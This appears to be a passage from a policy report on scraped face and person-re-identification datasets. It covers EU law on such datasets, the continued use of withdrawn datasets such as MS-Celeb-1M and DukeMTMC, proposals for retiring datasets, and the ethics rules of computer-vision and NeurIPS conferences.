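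These provisions fit a university that keeps its pictures on a secure server better than one that publishes them. Safeguards are hard to maintain when anyone can download the file, and the research allowance doesn't automatically cover a surveillance company that trains a product on it. Much also depends on national law, so researchers in different EU countries may face different rules for the same dataset.

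Regulators have used the GDPR most visibly against Clearview. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three fines:

- Italy, February 2022: €20 million, with a ban on further collection and an order to erase the data of people in Italy
- France, October 2022: €20 million
- Netherlands, September 2024: €30 million

The regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the pictures, had broken the special rules for biometric data, and had failed to respect people's rights to access and deletion. Clearview, an American company, has kept adding to its collection despite the European fines, though they may well have made it harder for it to find customers in Europe.

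The cases concern a company that built a searchable gallery for the police, which is a clear use of biometric data. They don't settle how a regulator would treat a laboratory that released a training set for research, or a supplier that downloaded one.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned selling, deploying or using an AI system that creates or expands a facial recognition database through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Police are not exempt. However, the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, and each condition excludes some cases.

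The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban on using AI to build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they treat a collection as such a database if someone could use it for facial recognition, even if it also has other purposes, and they do not treat posting a picture on social media as consent to face recognition. The ban does not cover scraping without AI or targeted searches for particular people or a defined group.

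MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace predate the ban, but whether it would cover similar collection today depends on the meaning of "untargeted". The MegaFace team took whatever faces its software found. The MS-Celeb-1M team searched for people on a list of 100,000 names, which might count as targeted, although the guidelines' own example of targeting, a police search for specific people, is much narrower.

It is also unclear when a training set counts as a face-recognition database. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, gives the mass collection of social-media photographs to train face-recognition models as an example of what the ban covers. But the text of the ban mentions only databases, and a folder of unnamed faces that a company uses once for training and then deletes is a less obvious case than Clearview's gallery.

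The guidelines exempt systems that harvest faces to build a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. A company could therefore scrape millions of real faces, train a generator on them, and train a recognition system on the generated faces, apparently without breaching this article. It would still have to comply with the GDPR and copyright law when scraping the real faces.

Article 2 of the AI Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. A university that builds a scraper only for its own experiments can probably rely on this exemption. Its position is weaker if it then offers the faces for download, because it is harder to argue that research is the sole purpose of a dataset that companies also use. The exemption applies only to the AI Act, so the GDPR would still govern the photographs.

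The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the research exemption unchanged and kept the scraping ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment withdrew nothing already in force and added two prohibitions, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and on those that produce child sexual abuse material.

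A new Article 4a matters more for datasets of faces. It allows companies to process sensitive data, including biometric data, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards and give no other party access to it. This helps a company that wants to test its own product on people of different ethnic backgrounds, but it provides no legal basis for releasing a dataset like Diversity in Faces, which was made so that others could study bias. Creators of a shared benchmark would need another basis, such as the consent that Sony obtained for FHIBE.

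The ban has a larger gap for databases that already exist. It covers creating and expanding a database, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as leaving the police free to search one scraped earlier. A separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement probably rules out most such searches, because it allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. It is unclear whether European police may use a database built outside the EU.

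The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include most systems for identifying people remotely by their faces, from August 2026 to December 2027. Under these rules, suppliers will have to keep track of where their training data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Nearly every account of how a public dataset ended up in a surveillance product lacks this information. Suppliers will have to show their documentation to regulators on request, but they will not have to show it to the people in the pictures.

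## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

Creators who regret releasing a dataset can take it offline the same day, without waiting for regulators. Withdrawal could limit downstream use by stopping people from getting the images. It could also signal that using the images is wrong, which would deter some researchers and give conferences a reason to reject papers that use them. This signal can matter even when copies survive, because people who still have the files can choose not to use them.

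Peng and colleagues tested both ideas in 2021 and found that the withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC fell short on each. Researchers were still training on the MS-Celeb-1M faces in October 2026.

### Counting uses after the withdrawals

Peng and colleagues started with a list of 54 face and person datasets, each with at least 100 citations. They chose the two most cited datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which was still available, because of its long history. In December 2020 they collected the more than 10,000 papers that cited any of the three datasets or their better-known derivatives. They then sampled 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and 400 papers for LFW.

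Kenny Peng went through the 946 distinct papers that remained and recorded whether each had used the images or a model trained on them, and in which version. This was often hard to tell. One paper reported using DukeMTMC and cited the original, but its image count matched DukeMTMC-ReID, the re-identification version. Peng couldn't settle the question in 42 cases.

The table shows the uses in papers from 2020, the year after both withdrawals.

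| What the papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A dataset made from it | 17 | 72 |
| A pre-trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the full totals would be roughly 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they had no way to find every derivative and the search engine they used doesn't index every paper. The study also doesn't cover companies that use a dataset without publishing anything.

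The study's detailed counts show no sign that use collapsed after the withdrawals. The year 2020 accounts for nearly half of all the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in the sample and about two-fifths of those of DukeMTMC, although both datasets were released in 2016. A 2020 paper that used one of them doesn't prove that anyone ignored the withdrawal, because the researchers may have finished their experiments before it or never heard of it. The study also can't show how many uses there would have been if both datasets had stayed online.

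Withdrawal did cut off access to the original Duke video. Peng and colleagues could not find a copy, and only one paper in the 2020 sample used it. Anyone who needed the full footage to study tracking across cameras probably could not get it. Three people asked on Reddit where they could still get the dataset, and one of them mentioned the privacy investigation in the same post.

The withdrawal of DukeMTMC hardly affected re-identification researchers, because DukeMTMC-ReID, which accounted for 63 of the 73 uses, was still available. It was one of two derivatives containing Duke images that Peng and colleagues could still find. A third, Occluded-DukeMTMC, had gone offline, but its creators' script for building it from DukeMTMC-ReID was still available, so anyone could recreate it in a few minutes. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*,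 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that had used Duke data since the takedown, some of them at CVPR. They called the removal "only a cosmetic response".

### From MS-Celeb-1M to MS1MV3

Adam Harvey calls copies and derivatives that outlive a withdrawal "runaway data". MS-Celeb-1M is the best-documented case.

Microsoft took down the dataset's website in the spring of 2019 (accounts differ on whether in April, May or June). By 10 June the files were on Academic Torrents, a site where users share large research files directly with one another. *Microsoft Celeb* reports that the files had been downloaded 44 times and that people in at least nine countries were sharing them. Most of the copies came from Hyper.ai, a Chinese company that said it was serving teachers and students. Microsoft could not stop the sharing, since each person who downloads a torrent can also supply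 it to others.

Few researchers wanted the original dataset anyway, because so many of its labels were wrong. They preferred the cleaned versions that other groups had made and were hosting. One was MS1MV2, the set of 5.8 million pictures on which Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace. Organisers at Imperial College London and InsightFace, the project that distributes ArcFace, prepared another for a competition at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2019.

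*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* describes how the organisers made their cleaned version. After the usual straightening and cropping, they used an ArcFace model to remove pictures that didn't resemble the others under the same name, and human annotators removed more of the wrong labels. This left 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. The organisers offered the dataset to anyone as a 25-gigabyte download, with prizes of $5,000 from Huawei and $3,000 from DeepGlint, a company whose website carried another cleaned version.

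Some months after Microsoft withdrew its face dataset, a workshop at one of the main computer-vision conferences distributed an improved version of it. Microsoft's licence had forbidden redistribution, but by then the licence was offline too.

The workshop's organisers also supplied trained models, which can be used without the photographs. Chris Dulhanty and Alexander Wong used one in 2020 to test whether a system more easily recognises the people in its training data. In 2021 Peng and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still online, along with five derivatives that contained its images. A developer in 2021 could therefore get the original dataset from a torrent, a cleaner copy or a trained model without visiting a Microsoft website.

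Even Microsoft's own researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after it was withdrawn. In November 2019 some of them published a paper on recognising facial movements, for which they had pre-trained a system on "the large scale publicly available MS-Celeb-1M dataset". They also put a smaller version of the dataset on the project's GitHub page, according to *Microsoft Celeb*. If it wasn't clear to the company's own staff that they should stop using the dataset, it probably wasn't clear to outsiders either.

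### Use in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Peng and colleagues' count, so the evidence for recent years consists of individual papers, which are easy to find for MS-Celeb-1M.

*Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) tests a new way of training face-recognition networks on MS1MV3, which it describes as one of two "large-scale public datasets". It gives the size as about 5.8 million images of 93,000 people, which combines the image count of MS1MV2 with the number of people in the workshop's version. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) trains on MS1MV2. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, October 2026) trains on MS1MV3 and reports 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people, so the workshop's files were still complete after seven years.

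Dias and colleagues tried to improve the dataset by looking for duplicates, bad crops, drawings and statues, and people whose pictures appeared under two different labels. Removing 15% of the images as duplicates raised average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.27%, and the network reached its previous accuracy with about 24% fewer training steps. They plan to release their lists of which pictures to keep, which will contain no faces but will make every surviving copy of the dataset more useful.

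These papers show that researchers used the data, but not where they got the files, which may have sat on a university server since 2019. They also show how renaming a dataset obscures its history. A reviewer who knows that Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M may not recognise it under the name "MS1MV3". The abstract and introduction of Dias and colleagues' paper use both names without mentioning the withdrawal.

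The Duke pictures are also still in use. Li and colleagues used DukeMTMC-ReID as one of their sources when they tested general AI models on re-identification in 2025. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the test presumably involved sending pictures of people on the Duke campus to OpenAI.

### What the withdrawals told other researchers

A clear request to stop might have discouraged some of this, but most creators never made one. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared how creators had explained six withdrawals and partial removals. The table draws mainly on that paper and shows four of the six. Tiny Images, the only one not yet mentioned in this report, was a collection of 80 million very small pictures from the web.

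| Dataset | Explanation | Did it ask people to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over" | No |
| DukeMTMC | An apology in the student newspaper, but nothing on the dataset's website | No |
| MegaFace | The website said the project had met its goals and upkeep would be a burden | No |
| Tiny Images | A letter on the website about offensive images and labels | Yes, and to delete copies |

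Microsoft said it removed the dataset because the competition had ended. In one respect this was worse than giving no explanation, because it implied that nothing was wrong with the data. The end of a competition gives researchers no reason to stop using its pictures, and most benchmarks stay in use after their competitions end. Peng and colleagues still count the removal as an ethical withdrawal because it came within days of a critical press report.

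The official pages also disappeared. By 2021 the MS-Celeb-1M address showed only filler text and the Duke address no longer worked. Someone who searched for either dataset would find working copies on other sites but no notice from the creators. The terms of use disappeared with the pages, so researchers who wanted to follow them would have struggled to find them. Peng and colleagues could find Microsoft's licence only in a web archive, and Duke's only because people who had made derivatives had copied it.

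Tiny Images was withdrawn with a clear request to stop using it, but Luccioni and colleagues found that it, too, was still in wide circulation. Two popular benchmarks built from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also remained available, and it was unclear from the letter whether its objections applied to them. The request may still have done some good, but nobody has measured whether use of Tiny Images fell faster than use of the Duke data.

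### Notices, identifiers and a register

Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a "deprecation report" when they withdraw a dataset. It would contain:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the harm it is meant to prevent
- a plan for ending access, telling users and dealing with derivatives
- a way for users to appeal
- a timetable
- rules on who may still see the data, and for what purpose
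- a request that authors of future papers confirm they haven't used the dataset

A completed example covers FaceFeels, an invented set of six million scraped faces. The imaginary laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the data, gives them 30 days to appeal, and asks another website to replace its copy with a notice. Emailing users depends on knowing who they are. The laboratory had kept their addresses, but Duke had put its footage on an open website and could not contact the people who downloaded it. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) therefore recommends that users register before they get access. Sony required registration for FHIBE, so it could contact users when it ended their licences.

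The second part of the proposal is a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that most journal articles have. A DOI is a fixed code that leads to a page the owner can update. If papers cited datasets by DOI, a reader who followed a reference to a withdrawn dataset would reach the withdrawal notice instead of a dead link. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found DOIs for only about 3% of computer-vision datasets. Peng and colleagues found none among the 38 they checked.

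Third, a large conference or professional body would keep a central register of withdrawn datasets. This would help most with derived datasets, if the register listed them by name. An entry for MS-Celeb-1M would have to list both MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 to cover the three recent papers above.

Adoption has been patchy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) still found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Some parts of such a process exist. The data-sharing sites Kaggle and Hugging Face issue DOIs, and Papers with Code, a site that catalogued datasets, put a warning on its page for Tiny Images. Under NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except for audits. The code points to a list of these datasets, and that list is the closest equivalent to the proposed register.

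*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends the deprecation report, though both come from the same research project. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the report to benchmarks in general and would let government agencies or industry panels declare a benchmark obsolete when its creators have moved to other work or don't want to do so themselves. There is little sign that any face dataset's creators have filled in such a report.

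Libraries and journals have separate rules for data, which differ somewhat from the approach of Luccioni and colleagues. Curty (2025), in *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*, describes guidance from two publishing-ethics groups, FORCE11 and COPE. Under this guidance, an archive should remove a dataset if it poses legal problems or risks to people that nobody can fix, and leave a "tombstone" page stating that the data once existed but not why it was removed. Omitting the reason protects the archive from admitting fault, but it would also leave researchers guessing why the data was withdrawn, much as they were after the Duke page vanished.

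Curty searched for datasets marked as retracted and found only 13 that contained actual data. Twelve had the retraction in the title, but only one of the archives had blocked downloads. The data in these cases was unreliable, and leaving such files up with a warning makes sense because others can learn from the error. But a warning doesn't help students who appear in a dataset without having agreed to be filmed.

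Publishers have labelled retracted journal articles and listed them in registers for years, but many are still cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 from nearly 53,000 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. The research index OpenAlex had records of 397, and for 212 of them (53%) it listed at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex itself marked almost all of the 397 as retracted, so the retractions were easy to find. Some of the later papers may have cited the work to criticise it, and an attempt to check this failed. Even so, a similar register of datasets would probably reduce careless use without ending it.

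It would do even less about companies because, as Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge, a firm can keep a dataset privately forever, and a product trained on it leaves no citation to check. A regulator can go further, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it settled its case against the photo app Ever. It required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photographs, as well as some of the photographs. The order covered the trained weights, which no dataset's creators have managed to recall. But it bound only one company, which the agency had already investigated, while MS-Celeb-1M has an unknown number of holders in many countries.

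### Removal and auditing

If a withdrawal did succeed completely, it would also remove evidence. Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, object to "inaccessible or disappearing datasets" because systems in everyday use may still depend on them. A company that trained a model on MS-Celeb-1M keeps the model after the pictures are gone, but outsiders can no longer find out whose faces it was trained on.

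Some of the best-known findings about these datasets depended on access to them. Harvey could count the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M only because its list of names was available. Microsoft had withdrawn the dataset before Dulhanty and Wong's paper came out, so they used the workshop's version for this one purpose, arguing that they could learn about commercial systems only from a leading model trained on a large dataset. If the withdrawal had made the dataset unavailable, they would have needed a different one.

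That is a good argument for keeping a copy, but not for leaving it on a torrent site. Luccioni and colleagues propose that the creators keep the data secure and give access only to approved researchers. In the FaceFeels example, researchers could apply for access to study fairness or the dataset's effect on real products, but not to train face recognition.

The line between auditing a dataset and using it is less clear in practice. Dias and colleagues rightly call their 2026 paper an audit, since they searched MS1MV3 systematically for defects. But they also trained a series of face-recognition networks on the repaired versions to see which repairs worked best. Anyone writing an exception for "audits" would have to decide whether it covers work meant to improve a dataset for its original purpose.

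With a locked archive, an institution also still holds pictures of people who never agreed to it. Some of them might prefer deletion even from a well-run archive, and honouring their requests would gradually make the archive less complete as evidence. The choice is easier for material other than the pictures. Microsoft could now put the licence, a description of how it collected the faces and an honest reason for the withdrawal back online without republishing any photographs.

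## What vision and machine-learning conferences require

Microsoft and Duke couldn't stop others from using the datasets they had withdrawn. Conferences have more leverage because university researchers and the research teams at SenseTime and Hikvision want to publish there. Since late 2021, the main vision conferences have had written rules about images of people. These rules apply only when someone submits a paper, after the images have been collected and the experiments run. A company can therefore train a product on the Duke footage without being bound by them, as long as it doesn't submit a paper.

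Of the three main vision conferences, CVPR meets every year, ICCV in odd years and ECCV in even years. The Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV) is a smaller annual meeting. NeurIPS covers machine learning in general and has a separate track for dataset papers.

### Where the rules came from

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist and ethics guidelines. According to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, the conference adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. The *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* call the code a "minimal standard".

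CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines for its 2022 meeting. It called this its first formal attempt to deal with ethical questions, and its main aim was to raise awareness. Reviewers could flag "glaring violations" for an ombudsperson, who advised the programme chairs, who choose the papers. The chairs could reject a paper in rare cases, for example if it contained clearly offensive content or used human-subject data without appropriate approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Later versions of the guidelines drop these examples and mention only "grave ethical issues", so authors now have less idea of what would get a paper rejected.

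CVPR (2021) also gave reviewers new checks to make on personal data, dataset release and social impact. It added its advice on withdrawn datasets on 8 November 2021, eight days before the paper deadline.

An ethics committee later replaced the ombudsperson. ICCV's *Ethics Guidelines* included a committee in 2023, and CVPR had one by 2024. The conferences have since reused each other's ethics text. CVPR 2026 and WACV 2027 adapted theirs from ICCV 2025, and ECCV 2026 drew on earlier ECCV and CVPR versions. Much of the wording is identical, including the examples, so authors who resubmit a rejected paper to another vision conference will face almost the same ethics rules.

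### What authors report about pictures of people

For CVPR 2026, authors submitted their papers in November 2025. If a paper uses personal data and an IRB has approved that use, CVPR requires only a statement to that effect. Without approval, authors should explain:

- whether an application for approval is pending
- how they obtained the data
- whether and how the people consented, or why the researchers couldn't ask them

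CVPR tells reviewers that authors "must have" ethics clearance or clearly describe how they followed ethical principles. Authors can therefore provide a good description instead of approval and a good reason instead of consent. The makers of a dataset like MegaFace could comply by explaining how they downloaded the photographs and why they couldn't contact the people in them, though a reviewer might find the reason weak.

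Reporting an approval can also hide a problem. The Duke researchers had IRB approval but didn't keep to its terms. A reader told only that a board had approved the study would not have learned that the cameras were outdoors or that anyone could download the footage. The rules also let authors put their explanation in the supplementary material, which reviewers needn't read.

CVPR asks less of researchers who use somebody else's public dataset. It encourages but doesn't require them to check how the dataset's creators collected the data and whether people consented, and reviewers shouldn't penalise a paper that leaves this out. If a popular dataset is still available but its IRB status is unclear, CVPR encourages authors to discuss this, for instance by explaining why they had no better alternative.

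Holding a dataset's creators responsible makes some sense, because a student who downloads a ten-year-old dataset can't easily find out what a university board approved. But the requirement then applies only to the paper that introduces the dataset, not to the hundreds that may use it later.

Users have to cite the dataset, and reviewers check that they have. CVPR 2025 also expected authors to specify which version they had used and encouraged them to discuss its licence. Naming the version would have settled some of the cases in which Peng and colleagues couldn't tell whether a paper had used the original Duke footage or a derivative.

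ECCV goes further by also requiring authors to follow the code of conduct of Springer Nature, a scientific publisher. For studies with human participants, authors must state that a research ethics committee approved or exempted the study and that the participants gave informed consent. Where appropriate, they must name the committee and give its reference number. Papers that break these rules may be removed from the conference and its proceedings.

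A reference number lets outsiders check a claim of approval. But the publisher's phrase "human participants" fits volunteers in a studio better than strangers in photographs from the web, and an ethics committee may exempt research on public pictures altogether. A paper on a scraped face dataset might then need only a sentence reporting the exemption.

### Surveillance on the list of harms

The vision conferences invite authors to consider seven kinds of harm. One is that a method could "develop or extend harmful forms of surveillance". The examples are collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data to predict someone's immigration status or another protected category, and any kind of criminal profiling. Surveillance of workers and revealing people's identities without their consent come under other headings.

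These are prompts for reflection and not a list of forbidden subjects. Authors also have a lot of room to decide what counts as "harmful". A group that has built a better way to follow people between cameras could say, as Dahua did, that the method helps find lost children, and conclude that the item doesn't apply.

Person re-identification remains an ordinary research subject at these conferences. WACV is introducing an evaluation and dataset track in 2027 and lists four earlier papers as examples of what it wants. The first presents MEVID, a dataset for re-identifying people in video. On the same page, WACV tells authors not to use DukeMTMC-ReID, so it objects to that dataset rather than to re-identification research.

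Authors whose work could do significant harm should discuss that harm, with attention to vulnerable groups and to possible remedies such as restricting access to a model or monitoring misuse. At CVPR, however, reviewers may not reject a paper solely because it lacks this discussion, and can only count a good discussion in the paper's favour. CVPR says it wants to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)", and it used the same words in its instructions for the 2022 meeting.

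The guidelines acknowledge that most papers present general-purpose methods and that harm often comes from the combined progress of many papers. A reviewer of one paper on sharper images can't say how much it will help a camera company. The same problem makes it hard to count surveillance papers.

Some of the advice is also easy to follow but of limited use. If a harmful application is incidental to a paper, the conferences advise authors to replace it with a harmless one and still mention the possible misuse. Their deliberately extreme example is classifying birds instead of ethnic groups. A team with a new tracking method could likewise demonstrate it on cars instead of students. That would avoid tracking the students, but the published method might work just as well on people.

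### Withdrawn datasets

DukeMTMC-ReID is the only dataset that the vision conferences' ethics guidelines name as off limits. CVPR has named it since the 2022 meeting, and ECCV, ICCV and WACV copied CVPR's wording. The choice was sensible because this derivative dataset was still in circulation after the original footage was no longer available, and Princeton CITP had found Duke data in CVPR papers.

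The guidelines state that authors "should not" use it, which sounds like a ban. The rest of the CVPR rules are softer:

- In its answers to authors' questions, CVPR advises against all withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, but accepts that some authors may need one, for example if they can't make a fair comparison in any other way. They must then justify the choice in detail.
- Reviewers learn that using a withdrawn dataset is "not in itself grounds for rejection". They should flag the paper, judge the explanation and consider whether another dataset would have done.
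- If the paper would be good enough without the experiments on that dataset, the reviewer can advise the authors to take them out. CVPR reminds reviewers that authors may not know about the withdrawal.

In practice, authors must avoid the dataset or explain why they used it. WACV gives the same advice, as does Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a page on a conference help desk.

A firmer rule bars reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers, from requiring authors to compare their method on a withdrawn dataset. Reviewers often ask for results on the usual benchmarks, so without this rule a researcher who had avoided the Duke pictures on principle could have had to choose between using them and having the paper rejected. The rule removes one reason to keep a copy of a withdrawn dataset, and authors can cite it if a reviewer asks for the comparison anyway.

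NeurIPS makes an exception only for audits and critical assessment, and tells authors to confirm with a dataset's creators that the data are still available. CVPR's example of a good reason, a fair comparison with earlier systems, mainly helps people who are building a better recognition system rather than examining the dataset's problems. A CVPR reviewer might accept the use of DukeMTMC-ReID to show that a new tracker beats an old one, but it would break the NeurIPS code.

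### From a flag to the programme chairs

CVPR 2026 had six programme chairs, about 900 area chairs and senior area chairs, and at least three reviewers for each paper. CVPR expected 15,000 or more submissions. A paper with an ethical problem goes through these steps:

1. A reviewer notices the problem, such as a new face dataset with no account of how its makers protected the people in it. The reviewer flags the paper and informs the area chair and the programme chairs, but shouldn't try to deal with the issue directly.
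2. An ethics committee assesses papers with significant ethical concerns and advises the programme chairs.
3. The programme chairs decide. They may reject the paper, but expect to do so "only in exceptional circumstances".

ECCV 2026 follows the same procedure. WACV 2027 leaves out the second step, and flags go straight to the programme chairs.

The guidelines don't specify who sits on CVPR's committee, how many papers it handles or what standard it applies. Reviews were due on 12 January 2026 and final decisions on 20 February, so a flag raised on the last day for reviews left just under six weeks to deal with it. The area chairs' task list has no ethics step, and CVPR tells senior area chairs to take any ethics questions to the programme chairs. CVPR doesn't publish its reviews, so outsiders can't look up which papers reviewers flagged.

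CVPR is much stricter about things that are easy to check. Area chairs flag papers for desk rejection (rejection without review) if the papers exceed the length limit "even by a single character". Reviewers who miss their deadline can have their own submissions rejected. Deciding whether a group had a good enough reason not to ask for consent takes judgement, and CVPR leaves that decision to a few people at the end of the process.

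### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS has a code with wider scope and harsher possible penalties. Its rules on data apply to a company's internal datasets as well as public ones. On privacy and consent, the code sets out the following:

- Datasets should expose as little personally identifiable information as possible, unless the people concerned have given informed consent.
- Anyone who creates a dataset with real data about real people should ask for their explicit consent or explain why they were unable to.
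- Researchers who interact directly with participants must go through their institution's review, or an informal equivalent if there isn't one.
- Authors must respect the terms of any dataset that has a defined licence.

The third of these would not cover many of the disputed datasets, because scraping photographs or filming a café through a webcam involves no direct interaction. The consent rule does cover them, but an explanation can satisfy it, as at CVPR.

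Researchers should consult local laws before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data. NeurIPS adds in its 2026 handbook that nobody should use surveillance to infer protected characteristics such as race, sexuality or gender, or to endanger anyone's well-being. These prohibited uses don't include re-identification. The code "strongly" discourages work that could deny people their right to privacy. Its rule on weapons is stricter, because NeurIPS doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make them more lethal.

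Every author must complete the NeurIPS checklist, which covers research ethics and social impact among other subjects, but answering "no" to one of its questions is typically not a reason to reject the paper.

Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS may penalize a breach of the code by revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions, sharing the authors' identities with related conferences or imposing sanctions at future meetings. It can investigate at any time, including after publication. The NeurIPS web page for the code mentions only the right to reject a paper, so an author who reads only that page could miss the other penalties.

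The power to act after publication would be useful for datasets, since problems often come to light years later. Duke released its footage in 2016 and withdrew it three years later, after press reports. However, revoking a paper would not recover copies of the dataset already in circulation.

### What an ethics reviewer does

The NeurIPS review form lets reviewers choose from several kinds of major concern, including "data privacy, copyright, and consent" and "human rights (including surveillance)". It discourages reviewers from flagging a paper for ethics review and also lowering its score. A flag should mean that the concern, if confirmed, would justify rejection.

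NeurIPS tells reviewers of dataset papers to request an ethics review only if the work appears to raise an ethical issue and they aren't confident that they can judge it or suggest a remedy. One of its examples is a reviewer who can't tell whether a dataset was collected with respect for privacy and consent. A reviewer who is sure about a problem should raise it in the ordinary review or with the area chair. A paper can therefore have a serious ethical problem and not get an ethics review, so the number of ethics reviews is a poor measure of how many papers had ethical problems.

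The ethics reviewers are volunteers who sign up through an online form. For 2026, NeurIPS asked each to review up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period that ended on 13 August. The two people in charge of the process came from Microsoft Research and Intel.

An ethics reviewer decides whether the concern raised by the first reviewer is valid. According to the 2024 instructions, some papers will turn out to have no ethical problem. The ethics reviewer also looks for other concerns and checks whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though they needn't eliminate it. Suppose a reviewer flags a new re-identification dataset because it shows commuters. The ethics reviewer might conclude that the commuters couldn't reasonably have been asked for consent, and recommend that the authors blur the faces and restrict access.

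The authors can read these comments and reply. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair then take them into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper. NeurIPS describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Its programme committee has sometimes rejected papers for gross violations of the code, and in those cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

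NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but the paper's authors decide whether to publish its ethics review. A reader can therefore see what reviewers thought of a dataset's labels but may not see what an ethics reviewer thought of how its makers collected the pictures.

### Rules that push datasets into the open

Conferences also want datasets to be public so that others can compare methods and reproduce results, which is why researchers released them in the first place. This can conflict with protecting the people in the pictures.

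At CVPR and WACV, authors who claim a new dataset as a contribution should make it public by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version of the paper is due. Authors may still use private data if they don't claim it as a contribution. For example, a surveillance company can report experiments on footage from its own cameras without sharing the footage.

ECCV has a more detailed policy. Its *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types* requires authors who submit a dataset paper to provide a stable web address for the data by the camera-ready deadline. If they don't, ECCV will remove the paper from the proceedings. They must also state in advance which parts of the data they won't release. Submitting the paper under another category doesn't necessarily avoid these requirements, because the programme committee can decide that it is a dataset paper and apply the same policy.

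ECCV allows reasonable restrictions, such as a form for requesting access, as long as the authors don't refuse everybody. But if privacy prevents any release, the dataset can't count as a contribution, and the paper needs another one, such as a new method or finding. A laboratory that films volunteers and promises to keep the footage private therefore gets less credit than one that publishes the same footage. It could avoid this by getting consent to publish from the start, as Sony did for FHIBE, if it can afford to.

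NeurIPS is stricter about access. Its track for dataset papers, renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026, requires authors to make the data available to reviewers at submission. Under the track's call for papers, reviewers must be able to get the data without personally asking the researcher in charge, and failure to comply is grounds for desk rejection.

NeurIPS (2026) permits restricted access only in exceptional cases where it serves the public good, such as with sensitive medical data. The procedure for granting access must be open to a large section of the public, work quickly and be certain to last for many years. The conference's model for such a procedure is PhysioNet, which provides medical data to anyone who learns how to handle data about human subjects and agrees to the rules. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk desk rejection.

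These conditions rule out some arrangements that would have protected people better than open release. If researchers had to request the Duke footage from the professor, for example, the NeurIPS track would now count that against the paper. IBM's procedure for Diversity in Faces, in which a researcher checked every questionnaire, would probably fail too. ECCV could accept a paper with either arrangement.

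NeurIPS's concern is reasonable because dataset makers who approve each user personally can turn away critics and competitors. But a procedure open to nearly anyone who takes a course will also admit the staff of surveillance companies. The course can teach them how to handle the data, and the procedure records who they are, but neither screens users for what they plan to build.

Authors may keep part of a dataset private so that nobody can train on the test data. The public part must still be the paper's main contribution. A benchmark whose images are all secret, like the NIST tests, would therefore be unlikely to qualify as a dataset paper.

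### Documentation in the NeurIPS dataset track

NeurIPS also requires a Croissant file, a description of the dataset in a standard format that software can read. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that the file must now include information about responsible use. NeurIPS lists the required fields, several of which bear directly on datasets of people:

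- personal or sensitive information in the data, such as gender, age or health
- the dataset's possible effects on society, including the risk of misuse and what the creators have done about it
- uses that the creators advise against
- the earlier datasets from which it derives
- how, where and when the creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data

The field for earlier datasets could help trace runaway data. Anyone who made a new derivative of MS-Celeb-1M would have to link to the original, and software could then find derivatives by searching for those links. Peng and colleagues had to trace derivatives by reading papers. A researcher could still hide a dataset's origin by leaving out the link, and the requirement doesn't apply to datasets already in circulation.

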